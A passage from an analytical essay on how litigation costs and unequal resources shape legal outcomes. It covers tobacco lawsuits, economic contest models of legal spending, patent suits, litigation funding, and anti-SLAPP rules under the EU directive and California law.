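These explanations are compatible. A lawyer paid only from damages has to weigh the chance of winning and the likely award against the cost of the case. Unfavorable law and skeptical juries reduced the chance of winning and the likely award, while the companies' tactics raised the cost. A case with a one in ten chance of winning $1 million is worth pursuing if it costs $50,000, but not if it costs $500,000.

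Juries directly rejected only a small share of the claims. By R.J. Reynolds's count, 127 cases began between 1954 and June 1980, and eight went to trial. The rest ended earlier, though lawyers may have dropped some because they expected a jury to side with the company.

Jordan's memo is also weaker evidence than its famous line suggests. SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo* reproduces a longer text, in which Jordan gives two reasons for the California dismissals, with cost second. The first was a court ruling that let asbestos victims collect an entire judgment from any solvent asbestos company, so their lawyers no longer needed tobacco companies to pay a share.

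The clearest evidence that cost decided a case comes from *Thayer v. Liggett & Myers*, which a federal court in Michigan heard in 1970. Geraldine Thayer, a widow, lost before a jury. Her two lawyers, from a five-person firm, faced lawyers from the largest firm in western Michigan and a large New York firm. A protective order kept Thayer's lawyers from sharing their findings with lawyers for other smokers, while Liggett's lawyers consulted whomever they liked.

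The judge then wrote that Liggett's exploitation of its advantage came close to denying Thayer due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and that such a denial would have required a new trial. But the question was moot "because plaintiff cannot afford further proceedings". Thayer therefore lost the chance of a new trial, though a new jury might still have ruled for Liggett.

Cost probably had a similar effect in *Cipollone*, where the family gave up a retrial that the courts had allowed, but the jury's view of Rose Cipollone's responsibility also made a large award less likely. These cases don't show how many of the hundreds of early plaintiffs would have won with equal resources. But cost did stop some who could legally have continued, and it probably deterred others from suing.

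Later figures suggest that cost still mattered after plaintiffs' odds improved. Between 1994 and 2005, plaintiffs won 31 of the 75 cases against Philip Morris that reached a verdict. But Henderson and Twerski report that individual smokers' cases pending against the company fell from 375 in 1997 to 88 in early 2010, excluding the special group of cases in Florida. They attribute the drop partly to the companies' continued refusal to settle. Many later plaintiffs had also started smoking after warnings were common, which weakened their claims.

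### Pooled money, public plaintiffs and leaked documents

In March 1994, about 60 law firms joined forces in *Castano v. American Tobacco*, a class action (one suit on behalf of many people) for an estimated 90 million addicted smokers. Each firm contributed $100,000, for a total of about $6 million, roughly the value of the money and time the New Jersey firms had put into their eight cases over nearly ten years.

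The pooled money let the plaintiffs match the companies and kept the case alive, but it couldn't overcome a legal obstacle. In 1996 an appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs because state laws varied too much for a single national trial.

In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general tried another approach, suing to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. Other states followed. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies couldn't argue that it had chosen to take the risk.

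The states hired private lawyers, who paid for the litigation and would have borne the loss if it failed, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. The lawyers could justify the risk because so much money was at stake. Mississippi eventually settled for $3.4 billion over 25 years, 8,500 times the award in *Cipollone*. The work a case takes doesn't grow in proportion to the money at stake.

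The evidence improved too. From 1993, whistleblowers released internal documents showing that companies had manipulated nicotine levels and suppressed information about health risks. Discovery in the state suits brought out many more. Public documents could help every later plaintiff, unlike papers under a protective order. According to a FindLaw commentary, lawyers who accused the companies of fraud had half of their case "already in the bag".

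By then the companies were spending more than $600 million a year on legal fees, and in these suits they gave up their policy of never settling. In 1997 and 1998 they agreed to pay about $40 billion to the four states closest to trial, and in November 1998 they reached a $206 billion settlement with the other 46. It's hard to say how much of this was due to money, because the states also had stronger evidence and avoided the argument about personal choice.

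### Reusing the findings of one trial

A Florida class action, *Engle v. Liggett Group*, led to a more direct way to cut the cost of each claim. After a year-long trial on questions common to the class, a jury found that smoking causes certain diseases, that nicotine is addictive, and that the companies had sold defective cigarettes and concealed information. The jury later awarded $144.8 billion in punitive damages.

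In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court threw out that award and ruled that the smokers' circumstances differed too much for the class action to continue. But it let class members sue individually and rely on the jury's common findings. They still had to prove the facts of their own cases, such as the smoker's addiction and the illness it caused. About 8,000 plaintiffs sued individually.

Suppose proving the facts common to all the cases costs $2 million and proving the facts about one smoker costs $300,000. If each plaintiff has to prove everything, every case costs $2.3 million. If n plaintiffs can share one set of common findings, the cost per claim falls to $300,000 plus a 1/n share of the $2 million.

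| Number of claims | Cost per claim without reuse | Cost per claim with reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,300,000 | $2,300,000 |
| 10 | $2,300,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 | $2,300,000 | $320,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,300,000 | $302,000 |

With an even chance of winning, each of 1,000 plaintiffs needs a likely award of about $600,000 to justify the cost, compared with $4.6 million without reuse. Reuse also stops a company from making each new plaintiff pay to prove again that smoking causes cancer. It doesn't reduce the $300,000 each plaintiff spends on their individual case, which a company can still try to raise by contesting the smoker's history.

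By October 2018, the companies had paid more than $800 million in judgments in these cases. Of the 258 cases tried by July 2019, plaintiffs and the companies had each won 102, and 54 had ended in mistrials. But Florida courts had held about 20 trials a year since the 2006 ruling, and at that pace the 2,300 cases still pending in October 2018 would have taken more than a century to try.

The companies objected that reusing the *Engle* jury's findings violated due process. Clement, Katsas and Murphy (2011) made this argument to the US Supreme Court in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, on behalf of R.J. Reynolds, which had lost a $28.3 million judgment to Mathilde Martin, a smoker's widow. At the *Engle* trial, the plaintiffs had described many different defects and deceptions, some of which applied only to certain cigarettes or certain years. The jury didn't have to specify on the verdict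 form which of them it had accepted.

Martin's husband smoked unfiltered Lucky Strikes. If the *Engle* jury had found a defect only in filtered cigarettes, she would have benefited from a finding it never made about his brand. Clement and colleagues cited a 1904 Supreme Court decision under which a verdict that could rest on any of several issues doesn't settle any of them.

The Florida appeals court in Martin's case had considered it enough that the *Engle* jury could reasonably have found all of the companies' cigarettes defective. Florida's Supreme Court rejected the companies' objections in *Philip Morris v. Douglas* in 2013. The US Supreme Court later declined to review the issue, which doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the result.

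The companies had a valid concern about accuracy, because when thousands of plaintiffs rely on one vague finding, the same mistake can recur in thousands of cases. A more detailed verdict form would have addressed much of this concern with little extra work. The companies had objected to the form at the *Engle* trial, before the jury answered.

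## Patent suits and models of legal spending

The tobacco suits show that cost stopped some smokers, but not how much of an advantage money gives in general. Economists study this with contest models, in which a party's chance of winning depends on the merit of its case and on both sides' spending. In a simple version, a party with a valid claim wins with probability

θx / (θx + (1 − θ)y)

where θ is the claim's merit on a scale from 0 to 1, x is this party's spending and y is the opponent's. With a merit of 0.8, the party has an 80% chance if both sides spend the same. Its chance falls to 50% if the opponent spends four times as much, and to 20% if the opponent spends sixteen times as much.

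### How far merit offsets money

In *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*, Katz (1988) treats merit as a head start. Each side pays for legal research to produce arguments, and each argument costs more than the last. The plaintiff wins if its arguments plus its head start outnumber the defendant's arguments plus a random amount, representing factors such as a judge's biases. If the number of arguments grows with the logarithm of spending, and the random amount follows a common bell-shaped curve, this model reduces to the formula above. A merit of 0.8 is then a head start of about 1.4 arguments, which an opponent can cancel by spending four times as much.

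Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, concluded that the justice of the outcome and the total cost both depend on how decisive spending is compared with the defendant's true fault. Their formula raises x and y to a power, α. When α is small, extra money has little effect. For a claim with a merit of 0.8, the chances of winning are:

| Opponent's spending | α = ½ | α = 1 | α = 2 |
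|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 times as much | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| 16 times as much | 50% | 20% | 1.5% |

In all three columns, an opponent with enough money can push a side's chance of winning as close to zero as it likes. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, find this unrealistic, since even unlimited spending may not win a bad case. In their model, a fixed share of each side's arguments is solid, and the other side can use the rest for its own case. Suppose 90% of the plaintiff's arguments are solid but only 60% of the defendant's. Every dollar the defendant spends then gives the plaintiff 40 cents' worth of material. The plaintiff's chance of winning is 65% with equal spending and 43% if the defendant spends sixteen times as much, and it never falls below 40%.

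Whether a party with a weak case can win by outspending its opponent therefore depends on what a model assumes about courts. A judge who can recognize a bad argument no matter how often a party repeats it would be closer to Osório and Luppi's model.

### How much each side spends

Models of this kind usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of spending levels at which neither side would gain by changing its own. Eastman and Viswanath (2003) show in *Repeated Interaction, Deep Pockets, and Litigation Spending* that if the outcome depends only on spending, each side spends a quarter of the amount in dispute. Both would be better off if they agreed to spend less, but each would then be tempted to cheat.

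The simple formula, with merit θ included, implies that each side spends θ(1 − θ) of the amount in dispute. For a $1 million claim with a merit of 0.8, each side spends $160,000. The plaintiff still has an 80% chance of winning, so the spending is wasteful but doesn't favor either side.

This changes if one side has more at stake. A company that expects a defeat to attract more claims, as cigarette makers did, stands to lose more than the plaintiff stands to gain. In equilibrium, the two sides' spending is in the same ratio as their stakes. For the same $1 million claim:

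| Defendant's stake | Plaintiff spends | Defendant spends | Plaintiff's chance | Plaintiff's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $160,000 | $160,000 | 80% | $640,000 |
| $4 million | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| $16 million | $160,000 | $2,560,000 | 20% | $40,000 |

In the last row, an unavoidable extra cost of $40,000, such as an expert witness's fee, makes a valid million-dollar claim not worth bringing.

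The plaintiff's spending rises and then falls because an extra argument is most likely to decide the outcome when the case is close. Katz proves a general version of this. If the side behind spends more, the case gets closer and its opponent spends more too, whereas if the side ahead spends more, its opponent cuts back. In the simple formula, a plaintiff who is certain the defendant will spend $4 million no matter what should spend nothing on a $1 million claim with a merit of 0.8.

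These calculations assume that both sides can afford their best strategy. If the plaintiff in the first row has only $50,000, the defendant does best to spend about $247,000, and the plaintiff's chance of winning falls from 80% to 45%, even though the two sides have the same amount at stake.

### Can a threat to spend force a settlement?

A defendant would rather deter a plaintiff by threatening to spend $4 million than actually spend it. But Katz points out that such threats are hard to believe, because once the plaintiff cuts back, the defendant has no reason to keep spending. Money already spent can make a threat more credible, since the defendant only has to consider the remaining cost when deciding whether to continue.

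Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, used this idea to explain how plaintiffs can profit from suits that cost more than they are likely to win. Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007), in *Advantage Defendant*, restate Bebchuk's example, here in thousands of dollars. The expected judgment is 100, and a full trial costs each side 140. If the parties had to pay this all at once, the plaintiff wouldn't sue, and the defendant could ignore the threat. Bebchuk instead divides the cost into two stages of 70, with a chance to settle before each. Working backward:

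1. Once the first 70 is gone, the plaintiff can spend another 70 to win an expected 100. It would therefore continue.
2. At that point, going to trial is worth 30 to the plaintiff and costs the defendant 170, so any settlement between 30 and 170 is better for both. Bebchuk assumes that either side is equally likely to get to make a single final offer, which gives an average settlement of 100.
3. At the start, the plaintiff can therefore expect to spend 70 and receive 100. The threat to sue is credible, and the defendant will pay to avoid the suit.

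Schwartz and Wickelgren object to the assumption of a single final offer. In real negotiations, the defendant can answer every demand with a counteroffer of 30, or 31 to break the tie. The plaintiff gets no more than that by going to trial, so the defendant never has to pay more. The plaintiff would then spend 70 in the first stage to receive about 30, so it won't sue.

They argue that the same tactic does work for defendants. Suppose a claim is worth 200. The defendant can raise a defense that costs each side 140 and reduces the expected judgment to 100. Paying 140 to save 100 makes no sense, so if the defense came as a single expense, the plaintiff could hold out for 200. In two stages of 70, the result is different:

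1. After the first stage, the defendant can spend another 70 to save 100, so it would continue.
2. The plaintiff would then have to spend 70 to win 100, and will accept 30.
3. By spending 70 in the first stage, the defendant therefore reduces the settlement from 200 to 30.
4. The plaintiff, foreseeing this, expects to spend 70 and receive 30, and drops the claim.

Of the 170 the defendant would save in step 3, 100 comes from the effect of the defense on the judgment. The other 70 comes from the cost the plaintiff would still have to pay. A plaintiff with a claim originally worth 300 would still get something, but only 60.

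The asymmetry arises because a plaintiff has to keep paying to pursue its claim, while the defendant is content to wait. Schwartz and Wickelgren find that it persists even when the loser pays both sides' costs. Hubbard (2016), in *Sinking Costs to Force or Deter Settlement*, finds sharp differences between what plaintiffs and defendants can gain by committing money early, for example by paying a lawyer in advance. In a separate paper on stalling, Hubbard argues that many uncontested debt-collection cases reach court because suing is expensive. The debtor gains by delaying, and the creditor's only alternative to waiting is to pay for a suit.

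Waiting can still hurt a defendant, though. A young company accused of infringing a patent may struggle to raise money until the dispute is over, and might pay well over 30 to end it. Schwartz and Wickelgren also assume that both sides know the costs and the odds. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (He, 2018) models the demands that some patent owners send before suing, where the recipient knows less than the sender and the threat to sue may be empty. A recipient who can't tell a weak claim from a strong one may pay both. *The Unexpected Value of Litigation* (Grundfest and Huang, 2006) adds that a plaintiff may learn during a suit whether the claim is worth pursuing, and can quit if it isn't. Sunk costs therefore give defendants an advantage under fairly specific conditions, but weak suits can still be profitable for other reasons.

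### Why invalid patents can survive

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to use an invention. Someone accused of infringement can argue that the patent office should never have granted the patent, but this is expensive. Kesan and Ball (2006), in *How Are Patent Cases Resolved?*, cite estimates of $500,000 to $3 million per suit. Courts presume a patent is valid, and the challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn it.

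If a patent begins to look invalid during a suit, the owner can offer the other side a cheap license. Suppose defeating the patent would cost another $1 million and a license costs $200,000. The accused company saves $800,000 by buying the license, and the owner can still use the patent against others. If 20 companies each buy a license, they pay $4 million in total, although one of them could have defeated the patent for $1 million. The owner wins by exhaustion even if everyone involved expects a judge to rule against the patent.

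From 1980, third parties could try to refute the claim more cheaply by asking the patent office to reexamine the patent, but few did. They could submit only patents and publications as evidence, had little part in the procedure, and couldn't appeal. If they lost, a court would probably give the same evidence less weight. Kesan and Ball report 200 to 400 reexamination requests a year, about a fifth of the number expected when Congress passed the 1980 law.

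### US patent suits from 1978 to 1999

In *Enforcement of Patent Rights in the United States*, Lanjouw and Schankerman tested whether a patent's type of owner affects what happens in a dispute. They collected 13,625 suits filed between 1978 and 1999, involving 9,345 patents. For comparison, they drew patents at random from the same technology classes and application years. They linked the suits to court records showing which ones settled and who won at trial. They adjusted the filing rates upward because courts had reported only about half of all patent suits to the patent office.

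The patent owner was the plaintiff in about 85% of the suits where the owner's role could be identified. The study therefore provides more evidence about whose patents led to lawsuits than about who got sued.

| Patent owner | Suits per 1,000 patents | Suits that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 35.2 | 94.7% |
| US companies not listed on a stock exchange | 46.0 | 94.0% |
| US listed companies | 10.4 | 94.1% |
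| Foreign companies | 4.2 | 94.5% |

Unlisted US companies, which are usually smaller, went to court more than four times as often per patent as listed ones. The chance of a patent ending up in court also fell from 1.7% if its owner had at most ten others to about 0.26% if the owner had more than 900. Later patents cited large owners' patents slightly more often than small owners' patents, so the difference isn't simply because large owners held worthless patents that nobody would fight over.

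Once a suit began, these differences nearly disappeared. Settlement rates were almost identical, and both listed and unlisted US companies won very close to half of their trials. Lanjouw and Schankerman tried to predict trial winners from 28 characteristics of patents and their owners, but none had a statistically significant effect. Owners with many patents did tend to settle sooner after filing, while owners much larger than their likely opponents tended to settle later, perhaps to show that they carry out their threats.

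### Does money matter before the suit?

One interpretation is that money doesn't matter much. Small patent owners who went to court settled and won at trial as often as large ones did. They may have sued more often because they had more disputes, or fewer other ways to resolve them.

We would also expect the same figures if money helps a company before anyone sues. Suppose a large company and a small one each have 1,000 disputes over patents of equal quality. The large company's threat to sue is convincing, so 900 infringers pay and 100 disputes go to court. Only 500 pay the small company, which has to sue over the rest. If 95% of the suits settle and each company wins half of its trials, the two will have identical rates of settlement and victory in the court records, even though the small company had to pay for five times as many suits.

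Court records also omit settlement terms and owners who gave up without suing. A small owner may settle for a tenth of what a large one would get, but both count as one settlement. Lanjouw and Schankerman cite earlier work by Lerner, who found that small firms avoid areas of research where larger firms are likely to sue them. The threat of expensive litigation therefore affects what small firms research even when no dispute occurs.

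However, the study gives only limited support to the idea that the advantage before a suit comes from money. It could also come from trading licenses, which owners with many patents can do instead of fighting, or from cooperation between companies that expect to meet again. Both explanations fit the data well. Suits were rarer in technologies where a few companies held most of the patents, and once an owner had more than about 100 patents, the size of the company made little difference. Size relative to likely opponents, which is closer to a measure of the power to threaten them, had a smaller effect. An owner that was 10% larger by this measure was only about 0.5% less likely to sue over a given patent. The data also don't include what each side spent.

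### What trials leave out

Parties choose which disputes go to trial, which is a problem for any study of trial results. Priest and Klein explained this in 1984, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews four decades of research on their argument.

In Priest and Klein's model, each dispute has a position on a line, and the plaintiff should win if that position is past a certain point, the legal standard. Each side estimates the position with some error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by more than the cost they would save by settling, divided by the amount at stake. If settling would save $300,000 in a $1 million dispute, the plaintiff's estimate has to be more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

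The two sides are most likely to disagree enough to go to trial when the case is close. Suppose the defendant rates the plaintiff's case one standard deviation (a typical error) lower than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly at the legal standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 16%, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case is two standard deviations short of the standard, the estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle. The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close, and plaintiffs win about half of them.

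This can hide the effect of money. Suppose defendants spend four times as much as plaintiffs in every suit. By the simple formula, claims with a merit of 0.5 have a 20% chance of winning, and those with a merit of 0.8 have an even chance. If both sides know this, they settle most of the weaker claims for small sums and take more of the stronger ones to trial. Plaintiffs win half of those trials. A researcher might conclude that spending has no effect, even though the defendants' spending reduced strong claims to an even chance.

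Klerman and Lee find good evidence that trials are not a random sample of disputes. In one study of medical malpractice claims, experts read the files of settled and tried cases. Claims in which they judged that the doctor had made an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. But a study of New York injury cases found almost no difference between settlements and the expected value of trial awards, so selection is stronger in some settings than in others.

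The prediction that plaintiffs win half their trials has only modest support, because most studies find a different win rate. The prediction assumes that the parties predict verdicts accurately and have equal amounts at stake. If one side has better information, it should win more often. A win rate near 50%, as in the patent study, is consistent with selection but doesn't prove it.

The similar settlement rates could also hide differences between owners if some of the patent suits counted as settled were instead decided by a judge's ruling on written motions before trial. Judges end many US suits this way, which is why Klerman and Lee put the general settlement rate at about two-thirds.

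### Repeat players

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) gave a broader account of unequal resources. It distinguished litigants who rarely go to court from "repeat players", such as insurers, who do so all the time. Repeat players build up expertise and spread its cost over many cases. They can accept losing some cases and can choose which ones to fight. They may settle a case that could set a bad precedent and go to trial in one that could set a good one, while an injured person with a single claim cares only about that claim. In the contest model, the repeat player has more at stake and would therefore spend more.

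In 1987, Wheeler and colleagues compared winners and losers in state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 and found that stronger parties had a fairly small advantage. However, few disputes reach a state's highest court, and a repeat player that settles its weakest cases will look stronger on appeal than it was across all its disputes.

There is also a little evidence on unequal stakes. Kessler and colleagues, whose study Klerman and Lee review, found that plaintiffs' win rate at trial was 3.8% lower when the defendant had more at stake. The contest model predicts a much larger drop, from 80% to 50%, when the defendant's stake is four times as large. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the selection of cases for trial would shrink the difference in win rates.

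Patent owners with large portfolios are also repeat players. In Lanjouw and Schankerman's data, their advantage was in staying out of court, so a study that counts only verdicts could easily miss it.

### Paying for the weaker side's case

A plaintiff who lacks money can turn to litigation finance, in which an outside investor pays for a suit in return for a share of the proceeds. In the earlier example, a plaintiff with a strong $1 million claim but only $50,000 had a 45% chance of winning. If a funder provides another $110,000, the plaintiff can spend $160,000, and its chance returns to 80%. The defendant's best response is now to spend $160,000 instead of $247,000, because extra spending no longer gains it as much. If the funder takes 30% of any award, the plaintiff can expect about $510,000 after costs, compared with about $397,000 without funding.

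Antill and Grenadier (2023), in *Financing the litigation arms race*, reach a related result in a more detailed model, where a suit unfolds over time and the parties bargain over a settlement. Funding strengthens the plaintiff, which increases the losses that come with large payments. But it can also deter the defendant from expensive tactics, and it sometimes leaves the two sides better off in total. They also find that funding doesn't necessarily encourage risky, frivolous suits. These theoretical results don't show how often real funding has these effects.

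A funder can also change who decides when to end a lawsuit. Ivashkiv (2025) describes a dispute between the food distributor Sysco and its funder, Burford. Sysco was suing its suppliers and was willing to settle early for less to protect its relationships with them. Burford wanted to hold out for a larger return and refused to agree when Sysco tried to settle in 2022.

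## Court rules that limit the cost of defending a valid position

Litigation funding gives the weaker side more money to spend. Courts can instead reduce how much that side needs to spend, as Susan Haines proposed when she asked for limits on the tobacco companies' depositions. Legislatures have written rules to do this in SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which people file to silence critics by making them pay for a defense. In a typical SLAPP, the honest side is the defendant, who has said something true or otherwise lawful.

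### Suing without expecting to win

Most SLAPPs allege defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg, 2025) estimates that defeating a typical meritless defamation suit in the United States costs a median of $39,000, and some defenses cost millions. Each side there normally pays its own lawyers, so a blogger who wins a typical suit still pays about $39,000, while deleting the post and apologizing may cost her nothing.

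The plaintiff's calculation doesn't depend on winning either. Suppose a property developer has a 5% chance of winning $100,000. The claim is worth $5,000, so spending $39,000 on it for the money makes no sense. But if the blogger's reporting could cost the developer $500,000 in business, and a suit has a 25% chance of making her withdraw it, suing is worth $125,000. Unlike the plaintiff in Schwartz and Wickelgren's model, who only wants money, a SLAPP plaintiff may be happy for the suit to drag on, because the critic is paying too and may hesitate to publish anything else.

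Plaintiffs can also file many suits against the same person. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing 48 when she was murdered in 2017. Even at $5,000 each, defending all 48 would cost $240,000. The cost of defending a suit can easily exceed the sum claimed. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*, the Croatian Journalists' Association counted at least 696 active suits against journalists and media outlets, with total claims of just over €3.1 million. That averages about €4,500 per suit, though not all of these suits are necessarily SLAPPs.

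Nobody knows how common SLAPPs are. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE) documented 1,303 between 2010 and 2024. It learns of cases from its member organizations and the people sued, so the count partly depends on how well connected these sources are. The count also leaves out threats that worked without a lawsuit. CASE's *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024) describes calling a case a SLAPP as "a value judgement", because outsiders can only infer the plaintiff's purpose. Judges applying the new laws sometimes have to infer it too.

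### What the EU directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) sets minimum protections that member states must write into their own law. Its preamble recognizes that such suits "may exhaust" the "financial and other resources" of people who speak out.

Article 11 of the directive lets courts dismiss a "manifestly unfounded" claim at the earliest possible stage. Under Article 12, the claimant has to prove the claim, as in an ordinary suit. Once the defendant applies for early dismissal, the claimant also has to give the court enough support to judge whether the claim is manifestly unfounded, so the defendant doesn't have to disprove every allegation first. Courts must handle these applications quickly, but the directive sets no deadline and doesn't suspend the rest of the case in the meantime. A claimant who loses at this stage must be able to appeal, and an appeal adds to the defendant's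 costs.

Article 10 allows a court to make the claimant provide security, which is money or a guarantee set aside for the estimated costs of the case. Those costs can include the defendant's legal fees and, where national law allows, damages. Security is somewhat like the bonds that participants in blockchain disputes forfeit when they lose. It ensures that there will be money to collect after the suit, but it doesn't pay the defendant's bills in the meantime.

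If the court finds the suit abusive, Article 14 lets it order the claimant to pay the defendant's full legal costs, unless these are excessive. Under Article 15, it can also impose penalties or equally effective measures, such as compensation. Withdrawing the suit at the last moment doesn't protect the claimant from either.

A court can dismiss a claim early if it is manifestly unfounded, and can order repayment if the suit is abusive. A suit is abusive if its main purpose is to prevent, restrict or punish public participation and it pursues unfounded claims, which can include a valid claim inflated beyond reason. Suppose an article reveals a minor private detail about a businessman, who could fairly ask for €2,000 but sues for €1 million. His claim isn't manifestly unfounded, so it may survive early dismissal. The journalist could then have to defend the suit to the end before a court finds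 it abusive and orders repayment.

The directive covers only civil and commercial cases with a cross-border element, and excludes criminal cases and arbitration. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, only 8.5% of the cases CASE documented between 2010 and 2024 were cross-border. The directive may cover somewhat more than that, because it treats a case as cross-border unless every relevant element is in one country, whereas CASE classified cases by where the parties and the court were. Criminal complaints, which are also outside the directive, made up 20% of the cases in CASE's 2025 report.

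### Which countries have adopted it

All EU member states except Denmark, which has an opt-out, had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) found final laws in seven of these 26 countries. On 15 July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries that had not reported complete measures, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

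| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Final law by the deadline | Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Parliament passed a law later | Croatia (June), Bulgaria (September) |
| No final law at the deadline, but not on the Commission's July list | Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Poland |
| On the Commission's July list, apart from Bulgaria | Austria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |

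The four countries in the third row had probably told the Commission that their laws were complete. Some countries in the last row may have passed laws since July. Euronews' *Βουλγαρία* (2026) reports the Bulgarian vote, and Delač's *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi* (2026) reports the Croatian one.

By a stricter count, no member state met the deadline. Agence Europe's *No EU Member State has met transposition deadline for Anti-SLAPP Directive* reported on a letter in which six press organizations called the national measures "alarming and incomplete". The two counts probably differ because a country can have a final law that campaigners consider inadequate. In November 2026 the law professor Justin Borg-Barthet told the European Parliament that several countries had adopted only minimal measures, as Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*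 reported. The Dutch bill, for example, changed the country's code of civil procedure only to allow security for costs. In Croatia, the opposition warned that suits would move to the criminal courts.

Austria still had only a draft at the end of November. The draft goes further than the directive by covering purely domestic suits, but the government had cut the maximum penalty from 100 times the value of the claim to three times, according to Komarova's *Austria* (2026). For a €20,000 claim, the maximum falls from €2 million to €60,000. The press organizations behind the statement want judges to consider the claimant's wealth too, since a rich claimant may treat €60,000 as an ordinary expense.

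### California's halt on discovery

By August 2025, 38 American states and the District of Columbia had working anti-SLAPP laws, by Keating and colleagues' count. The California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 425.16* (2024) shows how the stronger ones limit a defendant's costs:

1. The defendant has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike it, arguing that the suit targets speech on a public issue.
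2. Filing the motion stops all discovery. The court can allow specific requests if the plaintiff shows good cause.
3. The court normally schedules a hearing within 30 days. The plaintiff has to show a probability of winning, using the written claims and sworn statements.
4. If the plaintiff fails, the court strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees. If the motion fails, the defendant owes fees only if the motion was frivolous or intended purely to delay.

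Discovery is often the main expense in a lawsuit, as it was in the tobacco suits. In most of Europe the parties have much less power to demand documents and testimony from each other, so the EU directive's lack of an automatic halt to discovery matters less than it would in California.

Federal courts can also hear some state-law claims, but the federal appeals court for California has held that the automatic halt doesn't apply in federal court, as Advocate Magazine's *You just got SLAPPed; What now?* explains. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court at all, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest Developments*. In 2025, the federal appeals court for California also ended the right to appeal immediately when a federal judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion. A plaintiff who can sue in federal court may therefore be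 able to run up costs that a state court would have prevented.

### Stopping costs early or repaying them later

Early dismissal and a halt on discovery reduce the amount a defendant has to spend before the court decides. Fee shifting makes the loser pay some or all of the winner's legal costs, but only after the case ends. A defendant with enough money may care mainly about the final bill, but a poor one has to find a way to fund the defense until then.

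Suppose the blogger's defense would cost $39,000: $8,000 for the first response and a motion to dismiss, $22,000 for discovery and $9,000 for the trial. She has $15,000 and can't borrow. The suit is baseless, and any judge who reaches a decision will rule for her.

| Rule | Money needed to get a decision | Can she get one? | Her final cost if she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $39,000 | No | $39,000 |
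| Loser repays the winner in full | $39,000 | No | $0 |
| Discovery halt and early dismissal | $8,000 | Yes | $8,000 |
| Discovery halt, early dismissal and repayment | $8,000 | Yes | $0 |

In the second row, the rules entitle her to recover everything she spends, and she is certain to win if she can continue. But she runs out of money during discovery and has to settle, so the entitlement is worth nothing to her.

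Repayment can help if someone else will advance the money. Keating and colleagues note that fee shifting makes lawyers more willing to represent defendants of limited means. Suppose a lawyer puts up the missing $24,000 and gets paid only if the blogger wins and the plaintiff pays. If the blogger has a 90% chance of winning and the lawyer then has an 80% chance of collecting, the lawyer has a 72% chance of being paid and needs a payment of about $33,000 to break even. Security for costs makes collection nearly certain, which lowers the break-even payment to about $27,000. A court may still refuse to make the plaintiff pay more than the ordinary cost of the work, and then the lawyer has no reason to take the risk.

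When a judge can tell from the filings that a suit is baseless, early dismissal comes close to an absolute burden bound. Unless the plaintiff appeals, they can't make the blogger spend much more than $8,000, however large the plaintiff's budget is. But this bound applies to each suit separately, and a plaintiff who files ten suits can raise the total to $80,000. The blogger's protection therefore also depends on whether the law punishes repeated suits heavily enough to deter them.

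### Malpractice suits in Florida

The best-known US test of fee shifting came from Florida, which from 1980 to 1985 required the loser of a medical malpractice suit to pay the winner's lawyers. Plaintiffs who couldn't afford to pay were exempt. *The English Rule for Allocating Legal Costs* (Snyder and Hughes, 1990) uses insurers' records to compare claims covered by the rule with claims outside it. Under the rule, plaintiffs dropped more of their claims, but defendants spent more on those that continued. Contest models predict the higher spending, because each side has more to lose when it may have to pay both sides' lawyers.

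In *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (1995), the same researchers found that the remaining plaintiffs won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements. They concluded that the rule had improved the quality of the claims by discouraging weak ones.

The averages fit that explanation but don't rule out harm to people with good claims. Suppose there are 50 strong claims worth $200,000 each and 50 weak ones worth $50,000 each, for an average of $125,000. If the rule removes only 30 weak claims, the average rises to about $157,000. If it also deters 20 of the strong ones, the average is still $140,000. Researchers who see only the claims that people brought and pursued would see the average rise in both cases.

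As in other before-and-after studies, the comparison may also reflect other changes that affected malpractice suits around the time the law changed. The rule also benefited some patients. Florida's medical association had campaigned for it, but turned against it after courts ordered defendants to pay some very large fees to winning patients.

### When fee shifting favors the wrong side

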